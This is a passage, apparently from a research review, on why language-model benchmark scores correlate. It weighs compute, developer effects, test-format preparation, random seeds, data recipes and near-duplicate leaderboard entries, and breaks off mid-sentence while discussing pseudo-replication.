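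An effect of *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/0.79). A model from the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one from the last period to get the same score. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's matched those trained with only 2.3 times as much. Among models from the major developers, the remaining variation still amounted to a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

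The equation explains 53% of the variance in log-odds. That share is hard to divide among compute, period and developer because large companies tend to use more compute, as do later models. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the three factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute accounts for 32% of the total variance. Developer and period together account for about 21%, most of it due to developer, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

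That last share is large partly because many leaderboard entries have almost the same estimated compute as several others, so compute can't explain the differences between them. The 211 base models with known token counts appear in 770 entries, and a fine-tune takes its base model's token count when its own is unknown. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the model-specific share fell to 36%.

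### Differences between models and progress at the frontier

The same paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This figure is about how the best models reached their scores, not why the 809 models differ from one another, which is what the 32% describes. The paper attributes to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These shares depend on where the calculation starts, because log compute has no natural zero.

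Comparing the two models directly avoids that problem. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 0.79 each, these add 2.9 to the log-odds. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of only 2.5 in log-odds. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effect added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3.

Compute dominates this comparison because the two models differ so much in it. Two models chosen at random from the 809 usually differ much less, so their developers and fine-tuning matter more. Both results come from the same slope of 0.79. Correlations between benchmarks also depend on differences across a whole collection of models, so the 32% is more relevant to the general factor in a leaderboard. Compute would probably account for a larger share in a collection of the best models from each year.

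The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues removed every model whose compute estimate came from that source, the best recent model left was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed 1.5 to the rise in log-odds. The two scores imply a total rise of 1.8, but the paper's table gives 2.5, the same total as for GPT-4.5.

### What a second benchmark adds

An analysis of MMLU-Pro alone cannot explain why MMLU-Pro correlates with anything else. Compute might account for 32% of the variance on one benchmark and none on another, in which case it would add nothing to the correlation between them. If the same equation is fitted to two benchmarks, their correlation splits into two parts:

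correlation = √(R₁² × R₂²) × *f* + √((1 − R₁²) × (1 − R₂²)) × *u*

R₁² and R₂² are the shares of variance the equation explains on the two benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of predicted scores is *f*, and the correlation between the two sets of remainders is *u*. If the equation explained 53% of the variance on both benchmarks, compute, period and developer together could contribute at most 0.53 to the correlation. Anything above that would have to come from models that do better or worse than predicted on both.

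Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Compute again contributed most at the frontier, with a share of 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, so it is a common cause of scores on both benchmarks. Shared progress was worth 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times in the first analysis, and developers mattered somewhat more.

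The 90th and 10th percentiles of model efficiency differed 186-fold in mathematics, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. If each model were equally efficient on every benchmark, the two gaps should be about equal. The larger gap in mathematics suggests that some models benefited from work on mathematics in particular, as Mertens and colleagues propose. Part of the difference could be noise, because the log-odds scale magnifies small differences between scores near zero.

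The most useful number would be *u*, the correlation between a model's remainder on MMLU-Pro and its remainder on MATH. A value near zero would mean that the equation accounts for nearly everything the two benchmarks share. A high value would suggest another shared cause, such as good fine-tuning or a general ability unrelated to compute. The paper does not report *u*, but Mertens and colleagues have published their data and code, so another researcher could calculate it.

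### Contributors on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues analysed six benchmarks together, which let them separate effects on all six from effects on only one. They attribute 8.6% of the variance in scores to the contributor, or 7.8% when the analysis includes model size. This is more than they attribute to architecture and model type combined.

"Contributor" groups models by provenance, as recorded by the leaderboard. Many contributors fine-tuned or merged models that other people had made, so a model's contributor is not necessarily the company that designed and trained it. The category also captures how well a model is documented, whether it is still available, and unrecorded differences in training. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating it as the causal effect of a person. The 8.6% therefore doesn't measure developers' choices in Epoch AI's sense, although it probably reflects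 some of them.

The contributor effect's share of the total variance also understates its importance, because 43% of that variance arises from some benchmarks being harder than others. Contributors account for 15% of the remaining variance. Only effects that apply to every benchmark can make the benchmarks correlate. Those effects add up to 27% of the total variance, and the contributor effect makes up almost a third of that.

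By contrast, differences between contributors that vary by benchmark account for only 3.7%. Contributors whose models do well on one benchmark tend to have models that do well on the others, as expected under both of Epoch AI's explanations. The pattern is reversed for model type, such as chat assistant or unmodified base model, which accounts for 1.9% of the variance through differences that hold across all benchmarks and 4.9% through differences that vary by benchmark. Further training therefore seems to change a model's relative strengths more than its overall level.

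### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on the benchmark's questions. For example, it can include question-and-answer exercises in pretraining or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices training on the test task. The researchers consider these practices legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but think they make comparisons unfair when some models have had more preparation than others.

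They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. At about that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. Their equation for the percentage of correct answers was

accuracy = guessing level + *a* × max(0, log compute − threshold) + *d* × newer

where "newer" is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The coefficient *d* is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

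Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the MMLU test, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for the GSM8K test. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. The usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions) don't include a list of options in the prompt, and the researcher checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on these versions, but they had a large one when the same questions came with lettered options.

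| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models (percentage points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, likeliest continuation | 0.8 | – |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC, likeliest continuation | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag, likeliest continuation | 1.2 | – |

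The MMLU rows suggest that newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but had little additional knowledge. To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the older models to give them such an advantage, then compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each after both groups received equal further training.

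The adjustment also shrank differences between model families. Before it, Qwen1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU at any size. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. Mertens and colleagues' equation also compares models at equal compute, so some of what they call "secret sauce" or "shared progress" may be preparation for multiple-choice tests.

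### Equal preparation and the general factor

Skill at answering multiple-choice questions could produce correlations between benchmark scores without a general ability. It raises scores on history, science and common-sense questions together, and developers differ in how much they train it. Ilić's battery is especially vulnerable to this effect because it consists mainly of MMLU subjects, which are tested with multiple-choice questions.

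Yet equal preparation seems to make benchmarks agree more. After the adjustment, the equation explained 99% of the variance in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, up from 94% and 90%. By the formula for splitting a correlation, factors outside the equation can then contribute at most √(0.011 × 0.042), or about 0.02, to the correlation between the two benchmarks. Since the newer models no longer had an advantage, compute must account for almost all of the remaining correlation. In a separate analysis of the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores at first and 95% after training on 64,000 examples.

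*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a related result for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The benchmarks ranked models differently when the models took the tests without first practising the task. The rankings became much more alike after every model had practised through reinforcement learning, without a separate set of training examples, which shows that unequal preparation had been hiding agreement between these two benchmarks.

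Compute explains 32% of the variance in Mertens and colleagues' data set and nearly all of it in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues', largely because the two contain different models. Mertens and colleagues included hundreds of fine-tunes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only base models, spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute, and gave them all the same fine-tuning. This second design removes most of what developers do after pretraining, so it is good evidence that scale dominates among equally prepared base models. It is much weaker evidence about finished products, which still include that later work. It also cannot show whether compute raises one ability or many, because scores would follow compute closely in either case.

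### Transfer between skills

The main objection to the contingent explanation is that training in one field may improve performance in others. If training in mathematics also makes a model better at law and programming, a developer's spending on mathematics goes partly toward a general ability. Broad spending and a real common ability could then both contribute to the general factor.

The adjustment experiments contain one clear case of transfer. Fine-tuning on MMLU-style questions almost removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, although the training questions did not use those tests' own format, in which the model's answer is the continuation it rates likeliest. The skill that transferred was probably answering multiple-choice questions, which is useful across many benchmarks but much narrower than what most people mean by general intelligence.

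*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that after fine-tuning only on English data, models that gained more on the English version of MMLU also tended to gain more on the Chinese and Japanese versions. The gains transferred between languages, but the three tests cover similar academic material, so the result does not show that practice in one subject helps with another.

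The same study measured how closely each training data set resembled each test, using a program that compares the meanings of texts. The correlation between resemblance and the average gain from fine-tuning was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Useful training may help with many tasks, whether or not it resembles them, or the measure may be too crude. For example, a set of logic puzzles and a set of legal cases may require the same reasoning but share hardly any vocabulary or subject matter.

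Other results show improvements that stayed narrow. The five fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B described earlier differed by 21 points in programming but only three in general knowledge. On the leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which they identified by their use of a chat template, were 1.82 units better at following instructions than their general ability predicted, where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Their general ability was 0.22 lower, and their specific ability at reasoning about long stories was 1.03 lower. Hardy and colleagues compared existing models, so the developers who chose to tune theirs may also have started from different base models.

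Fine-tuning is usually brief, and pretraining or long reinforcement-learning runs may transfer better. A more direct test would be to train identical copies of one model at length, each in a different field, and measure every copy's gains on all the benchmarks. If the copy trained on mathematics also improved at law and programming, by amounts that matched those benchmarks' loadings on the general factor, that would favour a common ability. If nearly all of its gains were in mathematics, the contingent explanation would look much stronger.

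## Model families, checkpoints and repeated training runs

Leaderboards mix models that differ in size, data, design and age. Researchers have also built sets of models that differ in fewer ways. Models in the same family differ mainly in scale, as do checkpoints from a single training run. Repeated runs of one recipe have the same scale, so if scores on different benchmarks still correlate across those runs, scale can't explain the correlation.

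### Model families

Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component, roughly an average of all eight scores, captured nearly 80% of the variance. A second component for mathematics and programming and a third mainly for programming brought the total to about 97%.

Their scaling law links compute to these three components, which they call capabilities, and links the capabilities to benchmark results:

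capabilities = θ × log(compute) + ν

benchmark results = weights × capabilities

The weights are the same for every model. Each family has its own gain from additional compute, θ, and its own level at a given amount of compute, ν. Within families with a consistent recipe, a straight line in log compute explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

The fit is much looser across families because ν varies. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the first component by one unit in every family. Within a typical family, log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 0.6, and models scatter around the family's line with a standard deviation of 0.15. Compute then explains 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.0225), or 94%, of the variance within the family. Suppose also that when many such families are pooled, log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 1, and ν varies independently of compute with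 a standard deviation of 0.8. Compute then explains only 1 / (1 + 0.64 + 0.0225), or 60%, of the pooled variance.

A standard deviation of 0.8 means that a typical family needs about six times more or less compute than average to reach the same level. Real differences can be that large, as with the elevenfold gap between Falcon 180B and Qwen1.5 14B. In this example, scale would explain almost all of a general factor within one family, but 40% of the variance in the same component across families would remain after adjusting for compute. Some of the real variation in ν probably comes from differences in test preparation, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Qwen1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia followed much the same curve after equal fine-tuning.

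An R² above 0.9 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many families have only three to five sizes. For three models evenly spaced in log compute, a straight line explains over 90% of the variance whenever the middle model's score lies between 21% and 79% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Families with more sizes, such as Qwen1.5, give a stricter test.

The second and third components also tended to change linearly with log compute within families. This could happen even if scale acted only through one general ability, because Ruan and colleagues extracted the components from raw scores, which follow S-shaped curves. Small models improve on HellaSwag long before they can solve many GSM8K problems, so a component that contrasts the two benchmarks would change with compute. The trend therefore does not by itself show that scale alters a model's profile as well as its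 level.

### Testing the scaling laws on new models

Ruan and colleagues also used the three components to predict performance on other tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the remaining 30. The components predicted these scores considerably better than training compute did. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where the formulas still predicted scores well.

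These results show that, as models get larger and newer, benchmarks keep correlating in much the same pattern. They don't show that compute is the reason, because the predictions use a model's other scores, not its compute. If the first component were merely another proxy for scale, as Kearns argues, it should not predict new tasks better than compute does.

The component could still measure effective scale, meaning compute adjusted for how well each family uses it. Ruan and colleagues express each model's capabilities in this way, as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match them. On this reading, scale and training efficiency together produce the general factor.

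### Checkpoints of one training run

A checkpoint study tests one model at several points in its training. The number of parameters stays the same while the number of training tokens grows, so compute rises with each checkpoint. Most scores rise too, so they correlate across checkpoints regardless of which abilities they measure.

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each and tested 21 checkpoints from each run. To measure how steadily scores rose, they used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of checkpoint pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order. The correlation was 0.99 for both HellaSwag and TriviaQA, 0.88 for ARC Challenge (the harder half of the ARC science questions) and 0.87 for PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning).

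If two benchmarks have rank correlations of τ₁ and τ₂ with training time, their rank correlation with each other must be at least τ₁ + τ₂ − 1. Across the checkpoints of a run, the correlation must therefore be at least 0.98 between HellaSwag and TriviaQA, and at least 0.75 between ARC Challenge and PIQA. Such scores must produce a general factor, which mostly measures how long the model has been training.

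The order in which skills appear is more informative. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested small Pythia models throughout training runs of 143,000 steps. The models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. Their accuracy on science questions improved mostly after step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy dropped in all but the largest of the five model sizes, and it dropped most in the smallest. This effect is known as saturation. On several harder tests, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande, no size ever did better than guessing.

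Scores that start rising at different points in training don't prove that the skills are separate, because a single growing ability would also raise scores on easy tests before hard ones. A test's format can also delay the rise. In Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, scores on the usual lettered version of MMLU stayed near chance and had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with training time. Scores on the likeliest-continuation version, which uses the same questions, had a rank correlation of 0.95. In a 13-billion-parameter run, scores on the lettered version jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook those on the other version. Yet across 70 models of many kinds, scores on the two versions correlate at 0.92. An analyst who saw only the early checkpoints could easily mistake the two versions for tests of unrelated abilities.

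Near the end of training, scores grow more slowly, and random fluctuation accounts for more of the change in them. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models, which are open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 1 to 32 billion parameters. ARC Challenge scores for the 1-billion-parameter models still varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across these checkpoints. Benchmarks that fluctuated most between late checkpoints also tended to vary most between repeated runs. A factor analysis of these last checkpoints would mostly describe fluctuation, instead of the growth that would dominate an analysis of the whole run.

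### Repeated runs with different random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the text. Runs that differ only in their seeds have the same parameter count, token count and compute. They are the closest equivalent to children of the same age, although they also share a design and training text.

Before looking for correlations between benchmarks, a researcher needs to know whether the runs really differ. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so two equally good models rarely get the same score. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting values. The table compares the standard deviation of scores between runs with the standard error expected from the number of questions. Both are in percentage points and averaged over the 21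 checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Questions | Final mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from sampling questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
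| MMLU, lettered options | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Madaan and colleagues note that the variation between runs is generally below the 95% confidence interval. That interval extends almost two standard errors each way, so the table uses one standard error for a fairer comparison. All ten runs answered the same questions, so none had an easier set. If each run's mistakes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation that noise produces between runs is at most the standard error in the last column.

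The BBH runs differ by more than that. At least 60% of the variance between them must come from something that affects many questions at once. The same is true of MMLU, even though its scores are close to chance. For example, a model that is guessing may favour one letter, which would shift its score on thousands of questions without any difference in knowledge. For HellaSwag, the comparison is inconclusive, because noise could be well below its upper limit.

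Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated noise from real differences more precisely by training image classifiers 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. If the mistakes are independent, the variance in error rate between runs should be

variance = (1 / n²) × Σ ε(1 − ε)

where n is the number of test images and ε is the share of runs that get a given image wrong. After 64 passes through the training images, this predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Real differences in quality therefore had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. After four passes, the prediction was 0.22 and the actual figure 0.56, so most of the variance was real.

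Jordan also split the test images in half. Among the shorter runs, those that did well on one half also did well on the other, but this correlation almost disappeared with full training. By the same logic, benchmarks can't correlate across repeated runs that differ only in independent mistakes, so no general factor would appear.

Language models may be closer to the short runs, since developers usually train on most of the pretraining text only about once. Real differences can also arise in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which the variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling questions. Jordan found real differences between fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large, an older language model, but little real difference between runs of the smaller BERT-Base.

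### Correlations among the PolyPythias runs

PolyPythias is the best public collection of repeated language-model runs. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changes the starting parameter values and which texts are in each batch. At the end of training, two runs of the same size typically agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

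Van der Wal and colleagues did not publish correlations between benchmarks, but a variance in their results makes it possible to calculate the average correlation. They took four tasks on which every size beat chance: ARC Easy, PIQA, SciQ (another set of science questions) and LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage. They standardised the final scores on each task across the ten runs, then averaged the four scores for each run. If the average correlation between tasks is r, the variance of these averages is

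variance = (1 + 3r) / 4

Uncorrelated tasks would give about 0.25. The published variances are much higher.

| Parameters | Variance of average score | Implied average correlation between tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31 million | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160 million | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410 million | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With only ten runs, uncorrelated tasks could produce a variance anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.45 by chance, but all five figures are above that range. Each variance is also the smallest share of the total variance that the first principal component could capture, so it would account for at least 58% at every size. All models of a given size have the same compute, so scale cannot be the cause.

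At 410 million parameters, the factor mostly reflects failed training. Two of the runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training, and their accuracy dropped sharply. In a regression that accounts for 99% of the variation at this size, the worse of these two runs is 2.8 units below the mean, while the eight normal runs are all 0.3 to 0.5 above it. That one run contributes about four-fifths of the variance.

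The smaller models had no such outliers, so their correlations need another explanation. Saturation late in training may have lowered accuracy on all four tasks together, and more in some runs than in others. Runs might also have differed slightly in how well they learned to predict text in general. Either way, a one-dimensional pattern can appear among models that share a training recipe and budget, at least for very small models and easy tasks.

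### Different training data at the same compute

Changing the training text produces larger differences than changing the seed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of text, called data recipes, 14 model sizes and three seeds. Some recipes leave out code, mathematics or Reddit discussions. Others filter web pages more strictly for quality or blend two collections in different proportions.

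Every model in DataDecide has about 100 training tokens per parameter, so all fully trained models of one size used the same compute. The largest have about 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, which took 7 × 10²⁰ operations. At that size, the standard deviation between seeds could reach two percentage points for some recipes. The differences between recipes were still partly real, since Magnusson and colleagues found that the better of two recipes at 150 million parameters was also better at the largest size about 80% of the time.

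In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) come closest to reporting how benchmarks correlate at fixed compute. They trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, at 240 million and 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 20 benchmarks in four categories. At the smaller size, mixtures that raised scores on one benchmark often lowered them on others in the same category. At the larger size, positive correlations appeared within categories.

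With nine mixtures, a single correlation can fall anywhere between about −0.67 and 0.67 when the true value is zero. Averaging over many pairs of benchmarks reduces this error only partly, because all the pairs come from the same nine models. Fan and colleagues also averaged correlations only within categories, such as science or common sense, but a general factor depends equally on correlations between categories. Their results suggest that the positive manifold could be weak or absent among small models with equal compute, and could strengthen as models grow.

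### A factor analysis at fixed compute

No one appears to have published a factor analysis of benchmark scores among models with equal training compute. The DataDecide models would allow one without any new training. At the largest size, there are 75 complete runs, three for each recipe, and each score can be written as

score = benchmark average + recipe effect + run effect + question noise

To study the run effects, a researcher would subtract each recipe's average from its three runs and correlate what remains. To study the recipe effects, the researcher would calculate the covariances across the 25 recipe averages and subtract a third of the covariances between runs, because averaging three runs leaves a third of their variance. The researcher would then factor-analyze each set of covariances separately.

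Question noise inflates the variance of each benchmark but does not bias the covariance between two benchmarks, since they contain different questions. Jordan's method of splitting the test offers a way to remove it. If A₁ and A₂ are a model's scores on two random halves of benchmark A, and B₁ and B₂ its scores on two halves of benchmark B, then

corrected correlation = Cov(A, B) / √[Cov(A₁, A₂) × Cov(B₁, B₂)]

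The researcher could repeat the recipe analysis at smaller sizes and pool the results from all sizes. The law of total covariance would split the pooled covariance between two benchmarks into a within-size part and a between-size part. The between-size part divided by the total would be the share of covariance due to scale. Unlike the leaderboard studies, this calculation would not use parameter count or release date as a proxy for compute.

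The between-size share would apply only to the sizes in the collection. It would probably be very large if the researcher included every DataDecide size, because the smallest and largest models differ about 80,000-fold in compute. The ratio of tokens to parameters is also fixed, so the researcher couldn't separate the effect of tokens from that of parameters.

Twenty-five recipes are few for factor analysis, especially since several are variants of the same collection. With that many recipes, two unrelated benchmarks could have a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 by chance. *RegMix* (2024) provides results for 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different data mixture, which would narrow that range to about ±0.25.

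A strong factor among the recipes would show that scale is not the only source of the positive correlations among benchmark scores. But it would not establish a single general ability, because training on better web pages could improve many separate skills at once.

### Tests near chance

The main obstacle to such an analysis is that small models can't do many of the tests. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared ten kinds of model at matched compute on eleven benchmarks, then discarded three. WinoGrande scores stayed at chance, which is 50%, at every compute budget, and the score at 10²⁰ operations was 50.8%. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell as compute rose. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has only 100 questions and would have accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in a nine-benchmark average.

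All three of these benchmarks are in Fan and colleagues' common-sense category. Their smaller models used only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the correlations at that size may be weak partly because the tests hardly measure anything in such small models.

Heineman and colleagues measured this problem for the 25 largest DataDecide models. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the best and worst model divided by the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints, with both adjusted for the average score. If all 25 models were equally good, noise alone would produce a ratio of about 3.93. Assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that checkpoint fluctuation represents all the noise, the reliability of a benchmark is roughly

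reliability = 1 − (3.93 / ratio)²

The table shows the results of this formula for accuracy (the share of problems solved) and for bits per byte (how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, relative to the answer's length).

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Reliability | Ratio, bits per byte | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 0.96 | 64.6 | 1.00 |
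| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 0.89 | 14.9 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 0.84 | 35.9 | 0.99 |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 0.65 | 44.8 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 0.58 | 25.1 | 0.98 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 0.80 |
| MATH | 1.9 | 0 | 88.6 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.68 |

Two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.12 would correlate at no more than about 0.28, even if they measured the same ability. The recipes show no detectable differences in GSM8K or MATH accuracy, so no correction could recover those benchmarks' correlations. A factor analysis of accuracy would be limited to perhaps half a dozen fairly easy tests. Finding only a weak factor in those tests would be poor evidence about the strong factor among large models, which comes largely from tests that these small models cannot do.

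Using bits per byte removes most of the noise but changes what the scores measure. A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer because it has read more text in the same style, without becoming better at choosing that answer over the wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that, as models approached their largest size, such measures sometimes became worse at predicting which recipe would give the best accuracy. A general factor in bits per byte might therefore partly reflect how closely the training text resembles benchmark answers in general.

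### Why seeds and data recipes may give different factors

Changing the seed leaves the training text the same, so it is unlikely to make a model better at programming and worse at common sense. It probably mainly affects how well training goes overall. The failed Pythia runs are an extreme case, in which a single problem lowered every score.

At fixed compute, training a model on more code means training it on less of something else. In Fan and colleagues' mixtures, for example, web text made up 25%, 45% or 65% of the total, and code and reference material made up the rest. Changing the mixture in this way tends to raise some benchmark scores and lower others. Stricter quality filtering, by contrast, can raise many scores together, although a filter for educational pages may help with science questions more than with others.

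The strength of the factor therefore depends on which recipes the researcher includes. Suppose filtering and the share of code each account for half the variance in both HumanEval and HellaSwag scores. If filtering moves the two scores in the same direction and the share of code moves them in opposite directions, their correlation is zero across all the recipes but 1 among recipes with the same share of code.

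## What should count as one individual

Data recipes are one possible choice of rows for a factor analysis. A factor describes how the rows differ, so it depends on which rows are included. If every row is a fine-tune of the same base model, the factor describes differences among those fine-tunes. With one row per company, the same benchmarks may produce a different factor or none. The individuals that a factor describes are its reference population.

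### Correlations within and between families

Suppose that three model families contain three models each, with these percentage scores in mathematics and programming.

| Family | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 36 and 30 | 40 and 34 | 44 and 26 |
| B | 46 and 40 | 50 and 44 | 54 and 36 |
| C | 56 and 50 | 60 and 54 | 64 and 46 |

The two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across all nine models but at −0.5 within each family. On both benchmarks, family B averages ten points more than family A, and family C averages ten points more than family B. These gaps between families outweigh the trade-off within each one. The law of total covariance, with family in place of age, splits the covariance into 66.7 from differences between families and −5.3 from differences within them.

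Both correlations are correct. Someone choosing among the nine models can expect a model that is good at mathematics to be good at programming too. A developer choosing among versions of family B should expect the opposite, because the version with the best mathematics score has the worst programming score.

The correlation across all the models also depends on how many rows each family has. If people upload 20 near-copies of each model in family B, the table grows to 69 rows and the overall correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.17. With 40 near-copies of each, it is slightly negative. The correlation changes because family B now makes up most of the rows, even though the nine original models are the same.

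Reversals like this occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether a measure of similarity between a model's internal representations of two languages predicts how well the skill of recognising names carries over from one language to the other. The correlation is −0.18 across 396 combinations of languages and models, but 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 within the three individual models. The reversal arises because the model with the highest average similarity had by far the lowest average score.

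A correlation between groups can also disappear within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares models' confidence in their answers with how much those answers depend on the reasoning they write out. Language averages correlate at −0.97, but the correlation across questions within a language is −0.01. A cause that varies only between languages, such as how much a model knows in each one, would produce this pattern. Pretraining compute could act the same way on a leaderboard. It differs between base models but is the same for every fine-tune of one base, so it can make benchmark scores correlate across bases but not among those fine-tunes.

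### Near-copies on leaderboards

Most leaderboard entries have relatives on the same leaderboard. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The models include fine-tunes, merges, which combine the parameters of several models, and quantizations, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and 13 of its 18 direct descendants were quantizations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3 million recorded links between parent and child models on the site.

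The second Open LLM Leaderboard is similarly lopsided. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) identified the base model of 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 entries. Qwen2.5-14B is the base model for 332 of them.

Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies before their factor analysis. They describe uniqueness as a continuum, from new designs trained from scratch to clones, and note that researchers have no accepted rule for when a model counts as distinct. They tuned a clustering program on groups of known slight variations and used it to cut their 3,862 models to 2,680. They then dropped 264 that had since disappeared from the site and one duplicate name, leaving 2,415. They made a second sample of 1,599 by excluding another 816 based on names and parameter counts.

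For the third sample, the 591 models in their main analysis, they automatically flagged two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This crude rule can discard unrelated models of the same size if their names are short, because any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other. It can also keep two fine-tunes of one base model if their names are long and different. The three samples gave very similar results, which is good evidence that obvious duplicates did not create the general factor. But all three could contain many fine-tunes of the same base models.

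Hardy and colleagues kept the related entries and modelled their dependence. Their latent regression gives each contributor a random effect, a shared shift in ability for all the models from that contributor, so ten similar submissions from one account do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence about model size. However, contributor is an imperfect proxy for a model's ancestry, since different people may fine-tune the same base model and one person may fine-tune several. Their comparison of factor models lacks this correction and treats the submissions as independent.

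### How many independent models a leaderboard contains

Counting related models as independent is called pseudo-replication, and it makes results look more precise than they are. If *n* entries come in groups of *m*, and two entries from the same group correlate at ρ, the average score is only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent entries:

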